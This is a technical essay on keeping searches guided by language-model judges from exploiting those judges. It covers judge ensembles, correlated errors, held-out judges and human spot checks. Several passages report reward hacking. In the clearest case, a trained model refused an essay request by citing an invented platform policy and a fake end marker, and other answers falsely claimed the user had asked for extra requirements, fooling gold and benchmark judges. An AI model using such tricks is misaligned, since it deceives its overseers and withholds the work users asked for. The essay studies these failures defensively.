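Suppose each of k judges makes errors with a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The sum of the k errors has a variance of ks² + k(k − 1)rs², because it contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean error:

variance of the mean error = s² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

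With s = 0.5 and five judges, the standard deviation of the mean error is 0.22 if the errors are independent. If r = 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a single judge. Using ten such judges would lower it only to 0.40. Adding more judges can't reduce the variance below r × s², so the standard deviation here can't fall below 0.39.

This makes a large difference late in a search, when candidates hardly differ in quality. In the earlier example of a late-stage search, with the noise removed, the best of 100 candidates exceeded the average by 0.19 in quality and 1.16 in bias. With five judges whose biases are the same size and have a correlation of 0.6, those figures would be 0.22 and 0.93. If the biases were independent, they would be 0.33 and 0.42.

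Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every judge shares. If all five judges in an ensemble add two points for a confident tone, the mean, median and minimum all rise by two points. A penalty for disagreement between judges doesn't change, because every score rises by the same amount.

Agreement between judges can therefore be misleading. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the expected disagreement, meaning the variance of the judges' scores around their mean:

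disagreement = s² × (k − 1) × (1 − r) / k

The judges' disagreement and the variance of their mean error always add up to s². In the example, independent judges have a disagreement of 0.20 and a mean error variance of 0.05, while judges with a correlation of 0.6 have a disagreement of 0.08 and a mean error variance of 0.17. Among equally accurate judges, the panel that agrees more has the less reliable average. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, since a feature that all the judges overrate produces the same scores as real quality.

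### Ensembles of reward models

The early experiments used reward models, which are easy to train in several copies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup of Gao and colleagues, which uses a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement.

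They then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 75%. Quality still fell late in the process when they averaged the scores, but not when they used the lowest score or applied a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but stopped it only when combined with a small Kullback–Leibler penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its performance.

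Disagreement between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold during reinforcement learning on their mean score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the model trained on the mean was exploiting individual reward models, as the exploit in the table does.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members shared their pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining, as scored by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference,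 and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how reinforcement learning changed the models' answers. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists, compared with about half of the answers from models trained against the ensemble. Training for general quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

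Their explanation is that the trained model moves towards text unlike the preference data, where all the reward models can make the same wrong guess. Coste and colleagues' more optimistic result doesn't rule this out, because they used a reward model as their standard of true quality.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Prompted judges can come from different companies, so they may differ more than copies of one reward model. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the price. On one set, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4.

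The panel's advantage over its own members was much smaller. The best member scored 0.749 on that set and slightly outscored the panel on another. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. Nobody was selecting answers to please these judges, so the experiment shows that panels can grade ordinary answers well but doesn't test whether they resist a search.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) later measured how much the errors of 71 models overlapped on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

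*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In the same study, nine judges graded the answers of 39 models and gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accuracy was controlled for. A judge may therefore favour a generator's answers, as in self-preference, even if the two come from different companies.

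*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, k such judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones. At this correlation, that is about 2.2 for nine judges and at most 2.6 for a panel of any size.

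| Task | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation, AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer, RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI pair, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped very little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with 15 models. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on 84.3%, fewer than the 90.5% the best single model got right.

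These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because finding the best judge takes labelled examples. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so someone who didn't know which judge was best would gain an average of 4.5 percentage points by using the panel. Some of the apparent shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.7 independent ones.

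The same correlations also may not apply within a search. Kohli measured errors across different questions, while a search compares candidates for one task, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change their ranking. RewardBench is the closest match because it compares two answers to the same prompt, and the correlation there was 0.44.

### Panels under optimization

Afrin and Shihab tested panels using best-of-n selection. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting the answer with the highest mean score from five evaluators gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the minimum score instead gave 13, as did penalizing disagreement between the evaluators. Selecting with a single evaluator, chosen for its results on other problems, gave 9.

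The differences between the rules could easily be due to chance. The benefit of having more evaluators is slightly clearer, because Afrin and Shihab averaged over every possible panel. Five evaluators picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the scores of the chosen answers were less inflated. But even the best rules failed to pick a correct answer on 31 of the 44 problems where one was available.

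Yue and Vance used reinforcement learning, with a majority vote of five judges from different developers as the reward. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, much as one of the single judges had. The two models trained on the panel's verdicts refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could give before training. Strict single judges had caused losses of 53 to 98%, so the panel offered no visible protection. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer to these questions, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time.

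An exploit can also work on judges that weren't used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to write adversarial answers by training against one judge. These answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that relies on language model judges. The paper recommends studying ensembles in future work.

Optimizing against a panel might produce exploits that work on more judges than optimizing against a single judge would. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained a model to raise a judge's scores, suggests that training on several judges could make the method work better on unfamiliar ones. This is plausible because a panel filters out exploits that work on only one member, leaving those that work on most of them.

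None of these tests of ensembles used evolutionary search. Zhao et al. and Teng et al. each used a single judge in their evolutionary loops. The variance formula should still apply whenever a search selects on an average score, so an ensemble ought to slow the build-up of bias. But offspring still inherit whatever bias the judges share, and a long search may accumulate as much bias as a shorter search against one judge.

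### Making the judges differ

Since r sets the limit, adding a less accurate judge with different errors can improve a panel more than adding another good judge that makes the usual errors.

Choosing judges from different model families did little to reduce the correlation between their errors in Kohli's experiment. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

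**Prompts** are the easiest thing to vary. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the labels for all nine judges, the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. These results suggest that the shared errors come from the models and not from the wording of the question, though the experiment didn't test a panel that mixes prompts.

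Each judge can apply different **criteria**. One might score a research proposal's evidence, another its originality and a third its feasibility. If grand language raises the originality score, the proposal then gains on only that score. Taking the minimum of the three scores requires a proposal to be adequate on every criterion. However, a confident tone could still raise all three.

Giving judges different **information** looks more promising, because it changes which errors each judge can catch. One judge could read the cited sources while another sees the results of running the code. Yue and Vance's experiments, which allow a rough comparison, measured how much more often trained models refused former-state capitals than present-day ones, relative to models trained on equally strict random rejections.

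| Source of the reward | Excess refusals, Qwen model | Excess refusals, Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 61 points | 50 points |
| Majority of five judges | 46 points | 37 points |
| The same single judge, shown the correct answers | 0 points | 22 points |

Giving one judge the answer key helped more than adding four judges without it. Most searches have no answer key, but they may have documents, measurements or test results that serve a similar purpose. Su's model still fooled a judge that had the answer key, so extra information doesn't fully protect a judge.

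If only one judge can see the sources, its score shouldn't go into a median with the scores of four judges that can't. The program could let that judge reject a candidate for a false quotation and have the rest of the panel score the other qualities.

### Cost and rotation

A search with 100 candidates and five judges needs 500 judge calls per generation instead of 100. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* used one judge partly for this reason, and partly because rate limits and failed calls would have multiplied with each extra judge.

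The formula is a reason to keep panels small. With s = 0.5 and r = 0.6, three judges reduce the standard deviation of the error to 0.43, and two more reduce it only to 0.41. Coste and colleagues found little difference between four and five reward models. For people who train their own reward models, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared model, which takes much less computation than three full models and gave similar protection in its tests.

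A search can also have one judge score every candidate and send only the best 20 to the other four, which takes 180 calls in total. The other judges can reject a candidate that the first one scored too high, but they never receive a good candidate that it scored too low to make the top 20.

Rotating judges, so that a different one scores each generation, takes no more judge calls than using a single judge. An exploit that works on only one judge loses its advantage when the judge changes. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents, applies the idea to prompts by drawing a judge prompt at random for every call, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed wording. In an evolutionary search, it would be better to draw once per generation, so that competing candidates are scored with the same prompt.

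When selection is strong, rotating judges protects against exploitation less well than averaging their scores. Suppose a phrase raises one judge's score by 5 points and lowers the scores of the other four by 2 points each. The phrase lowers a candidate's mean score by 0.6 points, so a search that uses the mean of all five judges will tend to remove it in every generation. With rotation, the phrase has a 5-point advantage whenever the judge that favors it does the scoring, and it can spread through a small population in a single generation. By the time a judge that penalizes the phrase is used, every surviving draft may contain it.

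## Held-out judges and frozen test cases

Every judge in an ensemble affects which candidates survive, so candidates can adapt to all of them. A held-out judge scores candidates without affecting selection. If a search is exploiting its own judge, that judge's scores should keep rising after the held-out judge's scores stop. MADE's results on BigGen lacked this check.

### Two curves

The person running the search picks the held-out judge before the first generation, preferably a model from another company, given differently worded instructions. The program saves a random sample of candidates at regular intervals, and both judges score it. The search judge has to score the sample again because a surviving candidate's old score includes the luck that helped it survive.

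Suppose a search holds 500 candidates and saves 100 of them every five generations. The stopping rule, fixed in advance, has two parts:

- Stop when the search judge's average has risen at two checkpoints in a row while the held-out judge's average has failed to pass its previous best.
- Then go back to the population with that best average.

| Generation | Search judge | Held-out judge | Action |
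|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | Continue |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5.6 | Continue |
| 10 | 7.1 | 6.2 | Continue |
| 15 | 7.7 | 6.4 | Continue |
| 20 | 8.2 | 6.3 | First warning |
| 25 | 8.6 | 6.1 | Stop, return to generation 15 |

The held-out judge was stricter from the start, but this doesn't affect the rule, which compares each judge only with its own earlier scores. Waiting for a second warning guards against noise. If the scores in a sample have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 100 scores has a standard error of 0.1, so the dip at generation 20 could be chance. The fall of 0.3 by generation 25 is about twice the standard error of the difference between two such averages. The whole run uses 600 calls to the held-out judge and about 13,000 to the search judge.

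When the search judge's scores and the held-out judge's scores diverge, the held-out judge may be the one that is wrong. It may underrate a real improvement, or it may rarely give any candidate a score above 6. It helps to read candidates from generations 15 and 25 before discarding ten generations of work.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports curves of this kind from reinforcement learning. One judge marked each criterion in a rubric as met or not met, and its marks set the training reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same criteria, but their marks did not affect training. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores on medical questions rose until the end, while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step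 450. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the judge's and panel's scores stayed close together, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

Every 25 steps, the researchers also took only the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and measured the share that all three panel judges rejected. On the medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. A checklist search such as MADE could measure the same share in each generation. This share would probably give an earlier warning than the averages, which older, genuine improvements keep high.

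### How a held-out judge wears out

The stopping rule in the example already gives the held-out judge some influence, because its scores pick one of six populations. This selection is weak, because even if all six were equally good, the highest average score would be only about 0.13 points too high.

Letting the held-out judge pick the winner from the last 500 candidates is much stronger selection, since it amounts to a best-of-500 draw on that judge's scores. The held-out judge becomes a second search judge if the program passes the judge's criticism to the generator, or if someone rewrites the generator's prompt to raise the judge's scores.

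People can also make a held-out judge less useful as an independent check by tuning the search against it by hand. Someone who sees the two judges' scores diverge may edit the search judge's instructions and rerun the search, repeating this until the scores stay together. The held-out judge's scores have then helped select the final setup, even though no program used them.

The remedy is to keep a second held-out judge and use it only once, on the final result, after all decisions have been made. If a disappointing score leads to another search, that search needs a new held-out judge. The supply of such judges is limited because models from different companies share many of their errors. Test cases also become less useful as an independent check each time their results guide the search, but people can write new ones.

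### New judges and new cases

A candidate prompt or program has to work on many inputs, or cases. A search can overfit to the cases as well as to the judge, and different checks reveal the two problems.

| | Same cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Same judge** | Reveals luck in the scoring | Reveals rules that fit only the old cases |
| **New judge** | Reveals exploits that work on one judge | Reveals either problem, but not which one |

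A search for a single story has no cases to replace, so only the judge can change.

New test cases can expose some faults in evolved prompts, but others require a different judge. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a search to rewrite the instructions for answering Swiss law exam questions. One resulting prompt listed articles of the criminal code to avoid when a case pointed to defamation. Testing the prompt on other subjects would show that this rule is useless there, whichever judge marked the answers. Wahi's optimizer put a passage of standard terms around every explanation. With the same judge, that passage would raise scores on new contracts as much as on old ones, so only a different judge could expose it.

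Wahi's system checks only whether improvements carry over to new cases. Before a run, it splits the test cases into a larger training set and a smaller held-out set, with the same share of passes and failures in each, and it never changes the split. The models that diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt receive only the training cases. The system takes only the overall pass rate from the held-out set, because the optimizer could use details of the failures to fix those particular cases. It warns when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones.

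On the largest suite, which has 100 contract-editing cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases (nine cases) and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases (two cases). Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite can change the result by one. A language model judge also scored both sets, so exploiting the judge could have raised both pass rates by similar amounts.

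Wahi's other holdouts had four to eight cases, so each case changed the score by 12 to 25 points. If a new prompt fixes one case in nine, as the training result suggests, the chance that a holdout of n cases includes none of the fixed ones is (8/9)ⁿ. This is 62% for four cases, 39% for eight, 11% for 19 and below 1% for 50. With the smallest holdouts, the system would therefore often warn against a real improvement.

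New test cases work better against cheating that depends on the old ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting coding agents that cheat, found no cheating program that passed all the visible and hidden tests on an unambiguous problem, excluding programs built on rough heuristics. But failing a hidden test doesn't prove cheating, because the tests can have gaps. The paper suggests using hidden tests as a first filter to reduce the number of programs a language model judge has to read.

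Elganayni and colleagues changed both the judge and the cases. They ran their search with either Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, or DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one, and kept one prompt in each of six rounds. Both judges then scored answers to 2,541 new questions. The table gives the rise in score, out of 100, averaged over the four models that answered.

| Judge that guided the search | Rise with the same judge | Rise with the other judge |
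|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

All eight prompts still showed gains of 1.0 to 12.1 points when the judge changed. On average, the prompts developed with the lenient judge scored higher with DeepSeek-V3 than the prompts developed for it. Elganayni and colleagues suggest that lenient criticism leads to general advice and strict criticism to narrow rules. This fits the prompts they quote, but two judges differ in many ways besides leniency.

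The answers may have improved, but no person graded them. One successful prompt laid out a fixed six-part structure for answers. This structure could help with a law exam, or both judges could share a bias toward it.

### Gains that survived a second check

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, checked a prompt search for this kind of problem. The search, PDO, has a judge compare the answers that two prompts produce, concentrates on the most informative comparisons, and regularly adds variations of the leading prompt. Llama 3.3 wrote the prompts, judged the comparisons and scored the final answers, so PDO's high scores might have reflected that model's preferences.

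The test used ten prompts from PDO and ten from a rival program, SPO, along with the answers these prompts had already produced. Four other models scored the same saved answers from 1 to 5. PDO's lead, which had been 0.18 points with Llama as the judge, was 0.09 and 0.20 with two versions of Claude, 0.12 with Mistral-Large and 0.19 with GPT-4o.

The lead evidently didn't depend on using Llama as the scorer. But SPO also selects prompts with a judge, so any bias that both programs exploited equally would cancel out of the comparison. The four judges could see reference answers, which few searches have, and the re-scoring covered only one type of question.

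The same paper has stronger evidence from 16 sets of multiple-choice problems. A language model judge guided the search without the answer key, and the key was then used to measure accuracy. On unseen problems, PDO's prompts had the highest accuracy in 13 of the 16 sets. In one of them, Web of Lies, accuracy rose from 76.6% without a special prompt to 94.2%. On two sets, accuracy was slightly lower than without a special prompt. The results depended a good deal on the judge's ability. When two answers to a geometry problem differed, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time, and PDO did worse than SPO on that set.

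A larger test came from Anthropic's fellowship program in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that correct a fault such as deception or sycophancy in a small language model. Five agents worked on each fault and shared a leaderboard, so they could extend one another's best code. This resembles evolution, although an agent could also start from a new idea. A method's score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, and it was zero if any of them failed to improve.

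For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Because it could no longer serve as the final test of the chosen method, they used Petri for that instead. In Petri, one language model invents situations that might provoke the fault, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods reduced the fault in almost every comparison.

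Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

The audits also suggest that much of the later progress on the leaderboard had little value. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different ranks and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

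| Fault | Untrained model | Method near the middle | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

They audited only four methods per fault, too few to show whether quality had stopped improving or was improving slowly.

A frozen test can also be too small to reveal side effects. The researchers used 200 prompts to check whether each method preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. This ability fell for all ten winning methods, in several cases by about 10 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the methods do weaken this ability.

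### An exploit that spread to other judges

The main weakness of this procedure is that some exploits also work on the held-out judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes the clearest case, from reinforcement learning. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge, whose scores defined quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, then used those judges to supply the rewards for training other models. They used the gold judge to score those models' answers to 1,000 new prompts, but not to supply rewards.

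Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others, called reasoning judges, first worked through the evaluation in writing. The result depended on what they had learned from the gold judge.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | What it had learned from the gold judge | Gold judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Scores | Rose, then fell sharply |
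| Reasoning, 4 and 8 billion | Scores | Failed to stay high |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | Nothing | Improved only a little |
| Reasoning, 4 and 8 billion | Scores and written reasoning | Rose to a very high level |

The held-out check worked in the first three rows, where the training judges' scores kept rising but the gold judge's did not. The last row looks like a success, with both judges giving high scores on prompts the model had never seen.

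The researchers then read 100 answers from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick in all of them. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused and wrote that platform policy forbade essays. It then added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy banning this exact request. The gold judge treated the policy as real and gave the refusal the maximum score of 9.

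So the high-scoring model had learned to deceive the judge rather than to answer better. The gold judge's instructions already required it to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor, and several rewrites aimed at this trick failed to stop it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. Its answers claimed that the user had asked for extra requirements, which those answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept this claim.

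New test cases offered no protection, since a model can refuse any request. Agreement between the judges on ordinary answers also failed to predict the problem. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the written reasoning agreed with the gold judge almost as well as an 8-billion-parameter judge trained only on scores (85.9 and 86.0, where 100 is perfect). Training against the smaller judge produced answers that the gold judge wrongly scored highly, but the gold judge detected the exploits learned from the larger one.

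A held-out judge should not be a model that was used to train the search judge. The smaller judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and probably picked up its weaknesses too, which would explain why a model trained against them also learned to fool the gold judge. It doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled, so using a separately trained judge reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

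The transfer had limits. Models based on Qwen did less well on Arena-Hard, and the first Llama model scored only 39.1% on the technical prompts. The gold judge's scores began to rise steeply only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, when the judge had already scored at least 700,000 answers. Few evolutionary searches are that long, but a generator that can already flatter graders could start much closer to such an exploit.

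### When both judges approve

Two judges can agree because they share instructions. In the rubric experiments, the panel confirmed most of the improvement that gpt-oss-120b had rewarded. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports, in its review of such studies, that strong judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise, so judges' usual preference for longer answers can't explain this preference for the untrained model.

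A held-out judge should therefore do more than reapply the search judge's checklist. Asking it which of two whole candidates is better can reveal differences that the checklist omits.

Even when the curves part, they can understate the damage. Suppose half of any bias that the search adds to its own judge's score also appears in the held-out judge's score. This is a reasonable guess, since the judges' errors in Kohli's comparisons of answers were correlated to about that degree. If quality has changed by ΔQ and the search judge's bias by ΔB, then

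search judge's gain = ΔQ + ΔB

held-out judge's gain = ΔQ + ΔB / 2

The two gains differ by ΔB / 2, so subtracting this difference from the held-out judge's gain gives the change in quality. In the worked example, the held-out judge's gain by generation 10 is 1.6 and the difference is 0.5, so quality has risen by 1.1. By generation 15, the gain is 1.8 and the difference is 0.9, so quality is only 0.9 above its starting level. The stopping rule would return to generation 15 even though quality had peaked earlier. By generation 25, quality would be 0.6 below its starting level, while the held-out judge's gain would still be 1.5.

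If all of the bias appeared in both scores, the two gains would be equal and the curves would never part.

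## Human spot checks

When two judges share a bias and no objective test exists, a person has to read the candidates. A search may produce 10,000 of them, and a careful reader might get through 50 in a day, so the choice of which 50 to read matters a great deal.

### Choosing what to read

A random sample mostly misses the highest-scoring candidates, which matter most because exploits are concentrated among them and the search takes its final result from them. Exploits are concentrated there because they raise the score. If a search produces 10,000 candidates, the top 1% by score is 100. A random sample of 50 contains on average 0.5 candidates from that group and has a 60% chance of containing none.

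It is better to divide the candidates into score bands and read some from each. In this invented example, the readers and the judge use the same ten-point scale.

| Score band | Candidates | Read by people | Average overrating by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 20 | 1.5 points |
| Next 9% | 900 | 15 | 0.5 points |
| Remaining 90% | 9,000 | 15 | 0.1 points |

The plain average over the 50 readings is 0.78 points, but this figure is useless because the sample contains far too many top candidates. Weighting each band by its size gives the average for the whole run:

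0.01 × 1.5 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.15

The judge is off by only 0.15 points overall, but by ten times as much on the candidates the search might deliver. The top band may need to be very narrow, because in the story search, human ratings stopped following the judge's scores only above 0.995 out of 1.

Readers also need candidates from several generations, since the last generation alone can't show whether quality rose and then fell. Late candidates are often close relatives, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 50 candidates come from five families of ten, and quality has a correlation of 0.3 between relatives. By the formula for correlated judges, they give as much information as 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 14, unrelated candidates. If the program records parents, it can pick one or two candidates from each family instead.

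People should spend some of their reading time on candidates that the search judge scores much higher than the held-out judge does. This is an efficient way to find exploits that work on only the search judge. It can't find exploits that work on both, so people should also read top candidates on which the judges agree.

Automatic flags can waste reviewers' time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the language model judges that check messages from MagicSchool's AI tools for teachers and students. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct, so an analyst who read 500 flagged messages would have found about three real failures. The team raised this share to 49% by requiring repeated runs of a judge to agree before flagging a message, choosing a suitable model for each check and softening the rubrics. The revised checks still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious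 failures, but that set doesn't test whether subtler failures now get through.

For the final comparison, readers should see early and late candidates side by side in random order, without scores or generation numbers. The early candidates should be the best of their generation, because almost any late candidate would beat a randomly chosen early one. If readers prefer the late candidate in about half the pairs, they see no progress between the two generations, regardless of the judge's scores.

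### How many candidates to read

Suppose readers check n random candidates from a group and find no exploit. If a share p of the group contained one, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this probability at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty clean candidates therefore leave room for a rate of 6%, and it takes 300 to bring the bound down to 1%. The bound applies only to the group that supplied the sample. If the 50 came from all 10,000 candidates, as many as 600 could still contain an exploit, enough to fill the top 1% six times over.

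Finding a fall in average quality takes more reading than finding a common exploit. To compare two groups of candidates, such as generations 15 and 25, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With ratings on a five-point scale and a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

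| Difference in average rating | Candidates per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 |
| 0.5 points | 63 |
| 0.25 points | 251 |

Even with 63 candidates per group, the check would miss one in five real drops of half a point. Side-by-side comparisons need about 85 pairs to have the same 80% chance of detecting that readers prefer one generation's candidates 65% of the time.

Having two people read each candidate is usually a poor use of time for this purpose. If half the variance in ratings comes from the candidates and half from the readers, a second reader cuts the number of candidates needed per group from 63 to 48 but raises the number of readings from 63 to 96. A smaller set of candidates still needs two readers each to measure how much the readers disagree.

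### Comparing the judge with people

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing language model judges. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google advises developers to score the same output repeatedly to see how much the scores vary, compare the judge with human experts, and use several judges, such as one for each criterion.

Google recommends comparing a judge with experts using measures of agreement that correct for chance. If experts consider 95 of 100 candidates acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 95% of the time without identifying a single bad candidate. Its Cohen's kappa is zero. A useful audit set therefore needs plenty of bad candidates, including some that look good.

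*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human and model ratings on three scales across six benchmarks. Agreement between people and models varied substantially with the scale and was highest overall on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge may therefore appear to improve because the scale changed.

Google's advice is sound for choosing a judge but incomplete for running a search. Lagonsin's account doesn't mention testing the judge on outputs already optimized against it, and a judge that passes all three parts before the first generation could be badly wrong by the twentieth.

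### Correcting the judge's average

A small human sample can also correct the average of a much larger set of judge scores. The method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error on the candidates that people read and subtracts it from the judge's average on all candidates:

corrected average = judge's average on all candidates − average of (judge's score − human score) on the sample

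Suppose a judge gives 2,000 late candidates an average score of 8.2. People read a random 50 of them and give an average of 6.4, while the judge gave those same 50 an average of 8.3. The judge's average error on the sample is 1.9 points, and subtracting this from 8.2 gives a corrected average of 6.3 for all 2,000. This is slightly below the readers' 6.4 because the judge scored the 50 slightly higher than the full set.

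*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate for pass-or-fail verdicts. For scores on a scale, with N candidates scored by the judge and m read by people, it becomes

variance = variance of judge's scores / N + variance of (judge's score − human score) / m

Assume the standard deviation is 1 for the judge's scores, 0.8 for its errors and 1.2 for the human scores. The corrected average then has a standard error of 0.115, compared with 0.170 for the average of the 50 human scores alone. Without the judge, people would have to read about 108 candidates to get a standard error of 0.115.

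This advantage can disappear late in a search. In the earlier example of a late-stage population, the standard deviation was 0.2 for quality and 0.71 for the judge's errors, bias and noise together. With 50 perfectly accurate human readings, the standard error would be 0.10 for the corrected average and 0.03 for the plain human average, so it would be better to ignore the judge. PPI++, an improved version of the method, handles this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they carry little information, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains.

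For pass-or-fail verdicts, there is an older correction from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges:

share of good candidates = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good candidates that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails. People estimate both by labelling a sample. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of candidates, an estimated 50% are good. If it passes 30%, the estimate is zero, because this judge would pass 30% of candidates even if all of them were bad. Lee and colleagues calculate that narrowing the 95% interval for the zero estimate to less than 0.1 takes about 200 human labels, split equally between good and bad candidates.

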